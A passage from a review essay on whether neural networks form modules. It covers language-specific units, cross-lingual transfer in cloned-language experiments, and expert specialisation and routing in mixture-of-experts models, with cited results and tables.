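Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because predicting a single text can require several kinds of reasoning at once. For example, the last pages of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and some knowledge of how bullets travel. Separate units would keep these computations from interfering with one another. The theory of superposition makes a similar prediction because features that occur together need separate units more than features that never do. On this account, domains separate because they appear together, which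 is nearly the opposite of the guess about disjoint tasks. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the training data.

### Why the two groups found different things

The two sets of results differ most obviously in their choice of domains. Exam questions in biology and history differ in topic, but many require the same steps, such as recalling a fact and comparing it with the options. Adding numbers and inferring someone's feelings require different computations. Driscoll and colleagues found that tasks in small recurrent networks shared parts when they needed the same computation, so both sets of results may be correct.

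The method of selecting units probably also matters. A unit that is strongly positive for plural nouns and strongly negative for singular ones carries useful information, but its average absolute activity is the same for both. Averaging over every token in a question also hides a unit that matters only just before the answer. So the selectivity share may miss units that attribution would find.

Armstrong and colleagues also measured damage differently in the two halves of their comparison, using prediction loss on running text for languages and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. This makes the contrast between the two damage matrices hard to interpret, although the selectivity shares are still comparable. They describe the subject matrices as flat, but ablating a subject's units lowered average accuracy by 0.121 to 0.181 in that subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 in the others.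 These figures are apparently fractions, so accuracy in the matching subject fell by 12 to 18 percentage points. They may have called the matrices flat partly because ablating the units for elementary science lowered accuracy in every subject.

The ablation method affects the size of the damage more than its pattern. Replacing a unit's activity with its activity from the other version of a question pushes the model toward the wrong answer, while setting it to zero only removes the unit's contribution. When Han and colleagues set units to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the losses within a domain shrank to 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Losses in other domains were still smaller, at 0.6 or 0.7 points.

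The two groups also used models of different sizes. Among the six larger models, separation did not grow steadily with size. The ratio of damage within domains to damage across them was 6.1 in the smallest of these, 12.3 in one with 32 billion parameters and 8.5 in the largest. Separation could still change between 7 and 24 billion parameters. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found different units for grammars based on sentence structure and grammars based on word position. Most of the exceptions were in smaller models, which is preliminary evidence that size has an effect.

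I think the choice of domains and the selection method are the most likely explanations. Running the attribution method on exam subjects in the three smaller models would distinguish these explanations from the effect of model size.

### Units that respond to a language but are not needed for it

Work on language-specific neurons shows how much the selection method can matter. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared two ways of finding these neurons in LLaMA2-7B. An earlier method, LAPE, selects neurons by how often they are active in each language. CRANE traces the model's output backward through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it, then selects neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated in one language. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice tests after setting the selected neurons to zero.

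| Units ablated | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chinese, chosen by activity | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Chinese, chosen by contribution | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

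Ablating the units chosen by activity changed almost nothing, and the Vietnamese score rose slightly without the Vietnamese units. Units can therefore respond mainly to one language without being needed to answer questions in it.

Removing the units chosen by contribution did more damage, but these units were not cleanly separate modules either. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy by 15 points in Vietnamese and 11 in English. Removing the Chinese set harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing random units harmed Chinese more than removing the Chinese set did. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so Chinese accuracy could fall only about ten points before reaching chance. Le and Li describe the units as selective for a language but not exclusive to it, which fits the Vietnamese result much better than the Chinese one.

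Armstrong and colleagues also chose units by activity, but they found enormous damage. One likely reason is that they measured how well the model predicted running text. Units near the output that supply Chinese characters are essential for that, but they may be irrelevant to choosing between A, B, C and D. If so, both results are correct, and the Chinese units are a module for producing Chinese rather than for everything the model does in Chinese. Researchers could test this by ablating the same units and measuring the damage to both tasks.

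*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions need not correspond to single units. Removing the top two directions for a language raised the prediction loss much more in that language than in others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French directions together harmed French more than removing each one separately would suggest, but had no such extra effect on the other languages tested.

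Most of a model nevertheless seems to be shared across many languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed either a shared core or language-specific parts from six models. Removing the core disrupted all languages. Removing a language-specific part had a smaller effect, mainly on how well the model's activity predicted the brain activity of participants in that language. Removing either the English or the French part affected predictions for both English and French participants more than for Chinese ones, so even the language-specific parts were partly shared between related languages.

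Setting units to zero can also create misleading evidence of modules. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that one apparent "language network" may consist of units with extreme activity, whose removal disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to language. This concern applies less to the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who excluded the most active units and found that zeroing the units for one language did little damage outside that language.

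### Do separate tokens cause separate units?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that modules form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". The "only where" conflicts with the results of Han and colleagues, who found partly separate units for domains that share English. The claim could still be true if limited to the units that the selectivity share can detect, but we would then learn much less from it about modules in general.

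The evidence about where separation occurs is correlational, because no one varied the training data. English, Spanish, Chinese and code differ in grammar as well as in their input and output tokens. Code also shares many tokens with English, in comments and variable names. Without token counts, the researchers could not check whether less token overlap went with more separation.

Experiments on cloned languages come closest to a controlled test. Researchers renumber the tokens in part of a body of text, as Kallini and colleagues did with a second language, and train one model on both versions. The copy has the same grammar and meanings as the original but different tokens. If disjoint tokens are enough to separate tasks, the model should treat the copy as a foreign language.

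### Copies that share anyway

*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that nearly everything a model learned about a task in one language carried over to another with no words in common. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The researchers trained one on English and "Fake-English", made by shifting the code of every character. They then used only Fake-English examples to teach it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 78.0% on new Fake-English examples and 77.5% on English ones.

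Real languages gave similar results. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered transfer to Spanish, Hindi and Russian by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Word order mattered far more. Thoroughly shuffling the words during training reduced accuracy from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi and from 65.7% to 53.6% in Russian. Guessing gives about 33%.

However, the inputs were not completely disjoint. *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) removed the remaining links one by one in a small BERT trained on Bible text and a copy of that text treated as a second language. BERT adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position in the sentence, and both languages normally use the same lists. They also share special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word. During training, BERT replaces some words with random ones, which may come from the other language.

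The researchers measured how well they could match words and sentences to their copies using only the model's activity. A score of 1 means every match is correct.

| Change to the model or text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate position numbers | 0.30 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| No random replacement | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.12 |
| Larger model | 0.58 |
| Larger model and all three | 0.00 |
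| Copy has reversed word order | 0.01 |
| Different text in each language | 0.25 |

Removing all three links nearly eliminated the shared representation, and using a larger model as well removed it completely. The models still predicted their training text well, so a general failure to learn does not explain the low scores. Dufter and Schütze explain the effect of size by capacity. A small model has fewer parameters to work with, which favours one representation for both languages, while a large one has room for two. The small model also developed its shared representation earlier in training.

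The larger model was large only relative to its training text, which had 228,000 words. K and colleagues used about a gigabyte of text per language and found that more parameters did not generally reduce transfer, so a model of a given size may have spare capacity on one dataset but not on another. Depth mattered more in their experiments. When they kept the number of parameters nearly constant, the gap in accuracy between Fake-English and Russian shrank from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 points with 24 layers.

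This transfer appears to require some shared layers. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found that a model can transfer what it learns between languages with no common vocabulary if it uses some of the same parameters for both in its top layers.

### Copies that stay apart

Models that predict the next token, as chatbots do, depend more on shared tokens. Their training has no token for hidden words and no random replacements, so it creates fewer accidental links between languages. Kallini and colleagues trained 24 such models, each on English and one other language, with different amounts of token overlap. They then trained each model on the same sentence-judging task in English and tested it in the other language. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% with full overlap and from 33% to 43%, close to guessing, with no overlap.

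Sharing tokens helped even when their meanings differed between the two languages. In Chinese, accuracy was 36% with no shared tokens, 56% when the languages shared only the half of the overlapping tokens whose meanings were least similar, and 63% with full overlap. The models with no shared tokens still represented words with similar meanings in slightly similar ways, so the separation was incomplete.

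The same failure occurs with cloned languages, even though their grammar is identical. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained next-token models on English and copies of it, using 1.2 billion tokens in total. The table gives the models' perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 25 is as good as choosing at random among 25 equally likely tokens.

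| Share of the text in the tested language | Other text | Perplexity without the other text | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One copy, equally common | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| 10% | One copy, nine times as common | 48.4 | 32.8 |
| 10% | Nine copies, all equally common | 48.4 | 35.5 |

When the two copies of the language were equally common, the model performed slightly worse on each than if it had never seen the other. Training on the same sentence in the two copies changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with a similarity of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. With a split of 90% to 10%, the similarity rose to 0.53, and training on the more common copy greatly improved performance on the rarer one.

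*The Neural Race Reduction* suggests a reason, although Schäfer and colleagues do not offer this explanation. When each copy of a language has its own tokens, sharing speeds up learning only in the middle of the network, so two equally common copies can develop separate solutions at the same pace. If one language is nine times as common, the model learns its solution first, and may then learn the rare language faster by connecting it to that solution than by building a separate one. With ten equally common copies, a shared middle trains on ten times as much text as a separate one would, and the model also has less room for separate solutions.

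Both smaller and larger models benefited more from the uneven split than the medium-sized one did. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that small models share because they lack capacity, and large ones because they generalise better. Longer training widened the gap between even and uneven splits, so the separation under an even split was not just an early stage of training.

The effect was much weaker for real languages. With disjoint vocabularies and a 90/10 split between English and French, perplexity on French fell only from 34.1 to 31.9, and the two languages did not become more aligned. English and French differ in more than their tokens, so a model has less to gain from treating one as a version of the other.

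Other experiments test more specific kinds of transfer. *PreAlign* (2024) trained models on both English and a clone of it and found that knowledge transferred poorly between the two. Aligning the meanings of words before the main training improved the transfer. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the grammar rule that makes the verb in "Dogs on the donkey play" agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer noun, "donkey".

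They trained models first on text that contained evidence for this rule and then on English text without it. When both stages used English with the same tokens, the early evidence raised accuracy on the rule from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. German evidence raised it by 1.7 points and Japanese evidence by 0.5. When the first stage used English with different token IDs, the transfer clearly failed. The models learned the two languages one after the other, so the result is less relevant to training on a mixture.

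These experiments support part of the claim by Armstrong and colleagues. Disjoint tokens can keep two otherwise identical languages separate, but a dominant language, a large number of languages or a few overlooked links can undo this separation. The experiments measured transfer and similarity but did not ablate units, so the failure to transfer does not prove that each language had its own module.

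Similar representations don't prove that languages share a part of the network either. Wu and colleagues trained separate BERT models on different languages and could align their representations quite well afterwards. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests the same thing on language models trained on one language each, with no text or parameters in common. It finds a rotation that maps one model's representations of sentences onto another model's representations of their translations. Two modules inside one network could match in the same way without sharing any units.

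## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise by domain?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is built with separate parts, whereas an ordinary transformer develops them only if training divides up a large layer. Each MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Engineers adopted this design to save computation, but it also seems like an ideal test of whether disjoint tasks produce modules, because the parts already exist and training only has to determine which tokens each one handles.

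### How the layer works

The router is usually a single matrix P. It multiplies a token's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model, and produces one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each expert's e^score by the sum of e^score over all experts. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

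Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token gets the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs experts 1 and 2 and outputs

0.64 · E₁(h) + 0.24 · E₂(h)

If the first number in E₁(h) is 3 and the first number in E₂(h) is −1, the layer's first output is about 1.7. The layer does not run experts 3 and 4 on this token. Many models rescale the two weights so that they sum to 1, and some add shared experts that process every token.

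Left alone, routers tend to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster, so the router picks it more often still. Load balancing counteracts this with a penalty:

penalty = N · Σ f_i · p_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and p_i is the average probability the router assigns to expert i. With four experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if the experts share the tokens evenly and 4 if the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1.

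The penalty rewards even use of the experts, whether or not tokens are divided by domain. Sending each token to a random expert also gives a penalty of 1, so any division by domain has to come from the rest of the training.

### Competition between experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They wanted different experts to handle different cases instead of all contributing to every case, and found that whether this happened depended on the loss function.

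Suppose the right answer is 3, two experts answer 2 and 0, and the router weights them equally. If the loss compares 3 with the blended answer of 1, both experts get the same push upward, even though the first is nearly right. Jacobs and colleagues instead used

L = −log Σ p_i · exp(−½ · (d − o_i)²)

where d is the right answer, o_i is expert i's answer and p_i is its weight. Each expert now learns in proportion to its share of the sum. In the example, the first expert's share is 98% and the second's is 2%. The expert that is already better on a case therefore learns most from it, and the router learns to favour that expert on similar cases.

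They tested this on recordings of four vowels, which formed two pairs of similar sounds. Different experts came to concentrate on different pairs. Each expert was too simple to separate all four vowels, but it could distinguish the two vowels within one pair.

Current MoE layers keep only part of this competition between experts. When the router chooses two or more experts per token (k ≥ 2), the layer adds their outputs together before the loss is computed, so the chosen experts cooperate on each token.

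### When a router provably finds the clusters

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) later proved, in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, that a router can discover groups in the data without cluster labels. Each input in their study is made of several patches. One patch contains a mark that identifies the input's cluster, and another contains that cluster's feature, whose sign gives the right answer. A third contains a different cluster's feature with a random sign, and the rest are noise.

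A network that scores each patch on its own and adds up the scores cannot use the mark to determine which of the two features to rely on. Chen and colleagues prove that if the features are equally strong, any such network gets at least 12.5% of answers wrong, however many units it has. An MoE can do better because its router can detect the mark.

The proof that gradient descent finds this solution has two stages. In the first, the router spreads inputs almost evenly among the experts, because it starts with all its weights at zero and some random noise. Each expert meanwhile moves toward the cluster whose feature best matches its random starting weights. In the second stage, the router learns which experts do well on which marks. With somewhat more experts than clusters, every cluster almost certainly gets at least one expert, and the error on new inputs falls nearly to zero.

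In an experiment with eight experts and four clusters, the MoE averaged 99.5% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a single nonlinear network with the same number of units. In a run that reached 100%, four experts each received one whole cluster and the other four received nothing.

Clusters in the data were not enough to make the experts specialise, though. With linear experts, accuracy averaged 93.0%, and each expert received inputs from nearly all clusters. Chen and colleagues measured this mixing with an entropy that is zero if each expert receives inputs from only one cluster and about 1.39 if the clusters are evenly mixed. The entropy was 1.30 for linear experts and 0.10 for nonlinear ones.

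Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, proved a similar result for tasks with numerical answers. In cluster c, the answer is

y = f_c(w_c·x) + s_c · g(w_g·x) + noise

Each cluster c has its own function f_c, and all clusters share a function g, which is multiplied by s_c in each cluster. The multipliers add up to zero, so with two clusters, g might count positively in one and negatively in the other. A single network therefore gets contradictory training signals about g, and Kawata and colleagues prove that it fails to detect the clusters. An MoE succeeds because each expert first learns a little of one cluster's own function, which the router can use to tell the clusters apart. Their proof applies to a procedure that trains the experts and the router in separate phases and restarts the experts once the router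 has learned.

Both theorems assume that the data contain a conflict. In the first, the feature that gives the answer in one cluster is misleading in another, and in the second, the shared function changes sign. Disjoint tasks may not conflict in this way, so neither theorem guarantees that a router would separate them. Chen and colleagues also assume more experts than clusters, whereas a language model handles far more topics than a layer has experts.

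### Two early verdicts

Mixtral (2024), the first widely studied open MoE language model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Its developers reported seeing no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (quoted in *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). OLMoE (2024), which has 64 smaller experts per layer and uses eight for each token, showed clearer specialisation by domain when its developers compared the two models.

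The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) think Mixtral's result is probably due to upcycling, in which engineers start all the experts as copies of one trained feed-forward network. Another likely cause is the way most training programs balance the load across experts.

### Balancing within small batches

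Large models train on many processors, each handling a small batch of text. Most training programs calculate the load-balancing penalty within each small batch and then average the results. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a batch contains only a handful of texts, often from a single domain. The penalty then pushes the router to spread even a page of computer code equally over all the experts.

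For example, suppose a layer with four experts has divided perfectly by domain. Experts 1 and 2 each receive half of the code tokens, and experts 3 and 4 each receive half of the literature tokens. In a batch that contains only code or only literature, the penalty is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. If the program pools equal amounts of both before calculating, each expert has a quarter of the tokens and the penalty is 1, the value for even use. The division by domain therefore raises the penalty only when the program calculates it on single-domain batches.

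Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to 43 billion parameters and had the processors share their counts, so that the balancing penalty covered hundreds of texts at once. With small-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and the tokens in each domain were spread nearly evenly across the experts. With large-batch balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Different kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code. Few experts stood out for general English. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary transformers, where units separated by language and code but not by academic subject.

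The models also predicted text better. The table shows perplexity on new text for a model with 3.4 billion parameters, where lower is better.

| Number of texts in each balancing calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from halfway through training | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 after a tenth of training | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from halfway through training | 7.373 |

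Switching after only a tenth of training captured little more than half of the benefit, so routing patterns apparently become fixed early. To check whether variety matters rather than the amount of text, Qiu and colleagues also calculated the penalty from a random sample of tokens that was as small as the original batch but came from all the processors. Perplexity was 7.214, almost as good as with the full 512 texts.

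Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical reason for the harm. They write each hidden state in a batch as μ + ξ_i, where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. If μ favours one expert, it does so for every token, which unbalances the load. They prove, for a simplified penalty, that a router that balances the load must give μ nearly the same score for every expert, so μ has little effect on the choice. In a batch of pure code, μ includes whatever marks the text as code, so load balancing trains the router not to use the property it would need to send code to a code expert.

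They found some evidence of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a load-balancing penalty, and none in Trinity-Mini, which balances its load without one. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Routing follows the hidden states

Because the router is a matrix, it cannot treat two tokens very differently if their hidden states are nearly the same. For two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂,

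|P·h₁ − P·h₂| ≤ ‖P‖ · |h₁ − h₂|

where ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which hidden states vary most. They also compared pairs of tokens in five trained models. Tokens with similar hidden states always got similar scores, while tokens with different hidden states sometimes did and sometimes didn't.

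The same held for whole texts. Among 100 texts from general web pages and 100 from mathematical ones, those with more similar hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states, which is enough to explain why each domain seems to have its own experts. On this view, disjoint inputs lead to separate experts only if the earlier layers give them different hidden states. A token's context also matters. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used much the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

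These results are compatible with experts that specialise neatly by domain. The researchers also ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, and solutions to two different problems by the same model shared about as many. The way a solution was written evidently influenced the routing as much as the problem did. Because all the solutions were mathematics, this experiment shows differences within a domain and leaves open how far mathematics as a whole has its own experts.

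The experts a model uses while reading a prompt can be especially misleading. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. The two patterns of expert use diverged as the model wrote its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the final layers were preparing the opening of the model's reply, which is the same whatever the topic. The overlap shrank when they removed the markers that format a text as a conversation, and an instruction-tuned model without built-in reasoning showed no comparable overlap.

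### A committee that serves every domain

This problem is relevant to the strongest claim against domain experts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and recorded the routing in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weight, taking as many as the model uses per token. They then measured the overlap between each two domains by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

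The average was about 0.87 in all three models. OLMoE's lists contain eight experts each, and two lists score 0.78 if they share seven experts and 1 if they share all eight, so most pairs of domains had nearly the same list. In every layer, between one and five experts ranked near the top in almost all domains. Wang and colleagues call these experts a standing committee. Depending on the layer and model, the committee received between 14% and 71% of the total routing weight.

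By default, however, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the questions end with the same few words, as multiple-choice prompts usually do, the last token is similar in biology and law, and the model has to produce a letter in both. Much of the agreement between domains may therefore come from the question format.

Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four groups. They again found small committees with a large share of the weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers they report, the committees for web text have 28 members in total, and only eight of these also belong to the same layer's committee for the exam. We would expect about one by chance, so some experts seem to be used for nearly every kind of text, but most of the committee's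 membership depends on the kind of text.

They also masked the exam committee in one layer at a time, which forced the router to use other experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite normally answered 39% of the questions correctly. Masking the committee reduced this to 12% in layer 2, 9% in layer 10 and 3% in layer 26, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than 35%. On the questions it answered, the masked model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. This looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a reasoning skill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random experts, or equally used experts outside the committee, for comparison.

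Their interpretation allows for some specialisation. They found that the router repeatedly sent words such as "which" and "the" to committee members across domains, but sent chemical symbols and financial jargon to many different experts depending on context. A layer could therefore have a common core of experts for grammar and the structure of questions, and others for particular subjects.

### Many narrow topics per expert

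Lasy and colleagues propose that those surrounding experts are specialised, but that each serves a collection of narrow, unrelated topics rather than a domain. A layer has between eight and a few hundred experts, and text contains thousands of narrow topics, so every expert must serve many. An expert specialises by domain only if its topics are related.

For each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would pick it. A language model described each feature in words, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert's features all belonged to one topic, they would fall into a single group. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equally large groups would fall into 16.6 of them on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in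 OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions that prepare C programs for compiling and to herbs and spices.

The result rules out experts for single narrow topics but is weaker evidence against broad domains. A perfect medical expert would respond to anatomy, diseases and surgery, which might well fall into different groups among the 50, so it would not score 1. If some groups were much larger than others, the random figure would also be lower and the real experts would be closer to chance than they seem, which would favour the researchers' account.

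They give two reasons for expecting such mixtures. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, for the same reason that they can share units in superposition. Load balancing over small batches also spreads each domain's tokens across the experts, so each expert has to take some from every domain.

### Experts for narrow tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic and describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. To label an expert, they ranked passages by its largest effect on the model's activity at any single token and took the top 20. A language model wrote a one-sentence description, and a second model used it to tell ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it wasn't.

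They scored the descriptions with F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that are flagged. Most experts in three models scored above 0.8, but a description that fits every passage would score 0.67, because half of the passages are correct.

Lasy and colleagues ran the same labelling method on a harder test. They drew passages from an expert's ordinary activity instead of its peaks, and only 15% of the passages were correct matches, so a description that fit every passage would score 0.26. The labelling method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own method, which describes an expert through 45 separate features, scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively.

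The two results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. An expert may do one recognisable thing on the tokens where it has the most influence, but it does many things across all the tokens it receives. Describing its behaviour on the most influenced tokens can show what it is best at, but only a description covering all its tokens can show whether it is a module for that task.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test 30 of OLMoE's experts. If an expert's label was right, the expert should raise the probability of a particular next word. In most cases it was among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time, which they count as further support. But OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens anyway, and only the result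 for the matching sentences is informative.

Their most direct evidence about how narrowly experts specialise comes from sorting the vocabulary by meaning, first into 10 broad groups and then into finer ones, up to 5,000. For each expert in OLMoE, they compared the mix of words it promoted with the average mix in its layer. In the late layers, experts differed from the average far more at the finest level than at the broadest. Some of this is guaranteed, because splitting groups can increase the measured difference between two mixes but can't reduce it. If an expert promotes legal words twice as often as average, dividing those words into patents and criminal law will show at least as large a difference. The comparison therefore supports narrow specialisation but doesn't rule out an underlying broad specialisation.

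The researchers also tested how well single units inside experts identified 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. Units in MoE models did better than units in ordinary transformers. OLMoE, which uses one billion parameters per token, beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion. The search favoured MoE models somewhat, because it took the best result from all experts in all layers and tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done part of the sorting.

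### Images and text in one model

Models that process images and text with the same experts are a close counterpart to the picture-and-sound example. Such a model cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) fed 3,840 image patches and as many text tokens into three of these models and recorded which experts processed them.

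Most experts clearly favoured either images or text. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the largest group of image experts, 462 in all, received at most 5% of their tokens from text. The largest group of text experts, 433 in all, received only 60% to 65% of their tokens from text, so the typical text expert still processed many image patches. Gemma 4 showed a similar split between image and text experts. Kimi-VL did not, which Marsili and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of experts.

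This is the best evidence in MoE models for the original guess, because the two kinds of input hardly overlap and the router was not explicitly trained to separate them. However, the separation is one-sided, and we can't tell from the counts alone whether the image experts are useless for text.

The models organised images and text differently. For each token, Marsili and colleagues found the nearest neighbours by activity and counted how many shared its label. An image patch's neighbours usually came from the same dataset, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples, and dataset explained the neighbourhoods better than colour or position in the image did. A text token's neighbours shared its part of speech more often than its dataset. Since routing depends on hidden states, we should expect image experts to divide by subject and text experts by grammar.

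Satellite and tissue images differ in texture as well as subject, so a further comparison used 200 classes of everyday objects within one dataset. Classes with related meanings shared more experts, even when they looked quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs. The correlation between difference in meaning and overlap in experts was −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation, so routing depends partly on meaning but mostly on other factors.

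The researchers could also predict some of the specialisation without running any images through the model. They converted each expert's row of router weights into the words it most resembles, and marked an expert as medical, for example, if at least nine of the top ten words were medical. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, this identified 23 experts for medicine, 44 for mathematics and 34 for satellite images. Most of these groups were most active on data from their own domain, though the mathematics group was a poor match for mathematical text. Training only the matching experts' networks adapted the model to a new domain as well as training the whole model did. This suggests that the chosen experts can learn what the domain requires, but it doesn't show that the model depended on them for that domain before the training.

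### Why narrow specialists can look like generalists

The disagreement shrinks once we separate narrow topics from broad domains. Suppose text contains 1,000 equally common narrow topics, 100 of them medical, and each expert handles 15 topics picked at random. The router then sorts tokens precisely by topic, but an average of 1.5 of each expert's topics are medical. That is 10%, the same as medicine's share of all text. A researcher who measured only how often each expert handles medicine would find nothing unusual about most of them.

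About a fifth of the experts would have no medical topics, and about one in 18 would have four or more. The latter would look like medical specialists, even though they mostly processed other topics. One study of this router could therefore report no obvious pattern by topic, another could list apparent domain experts, and a third could find that each expert serves many unrelated topics. Frequent words are a further complication, because they occur in every domain and can dominate an average over all tokens.

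Experts specialise more clearly in particular languages, code and images, where the tokens themselves differ most. Standard training only weakly separates subjects written in the same language, so some researchers have developed methods such as EMO, which changes pretraining to encourage experts to specialise in whole domains.

### Being used and being needed

Nearly all of this evidence comes from counting how often the router picks an expert. How often a part is used is a poor guide to whether the model needs it, as Le and Li found for language-specific units in an ordinary transformer.

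Rarely used experts can matter too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick used one handwritten paragraph to find the 12 most used of the 32 experts in each late layer of gpt-oss-20b, then removed the other 20. With one or two layers pruned, the model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts from four topics. It rose substantially on text that included answers, so testing only on prompts would have made the removed experts seem dispensable.

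Experts can be similar without being interchangeable. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) compared the inputs of different experts in six MoE models. The main directions in which tokens varied differed about as much between two experts as between one expert's overall input and small neighbourhoods within it, so the experts did not divide the space into separate regions. Even so, the experts the router chose fitted each token better than similarly busy alternatives. Adding a lower-ranked expert to those ranked above it clearly improved next-word prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons across three of the models, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

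To show that experts are modules for domains, a researcher would need a double dissociation between domains, compared against the effect of removing random experts that are used equally often. Some existing results come close. Lasy and colleagues discuss one study that removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, and another in which switching off a few experts made a model stop or start refusing unsafe requests. They reply that such results show an expert takes part in a task, but it may do other things too. The code result is also ambiguous because the removed experts may serve other domains, or the model may be able to lose them with little harm to any ability.

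## What makes separable parts appear when the data alone do not produce them?

After ordinary training, different domains often share the same parts of a network, even in mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into parts from the start. Researchers who want parts they can remove or run alone have therefore changed the training. Each change also tests what was missing, because if an added signal or penalty produces separable parts, ordinary training probably did not supply it.

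### One pool of experts for each document

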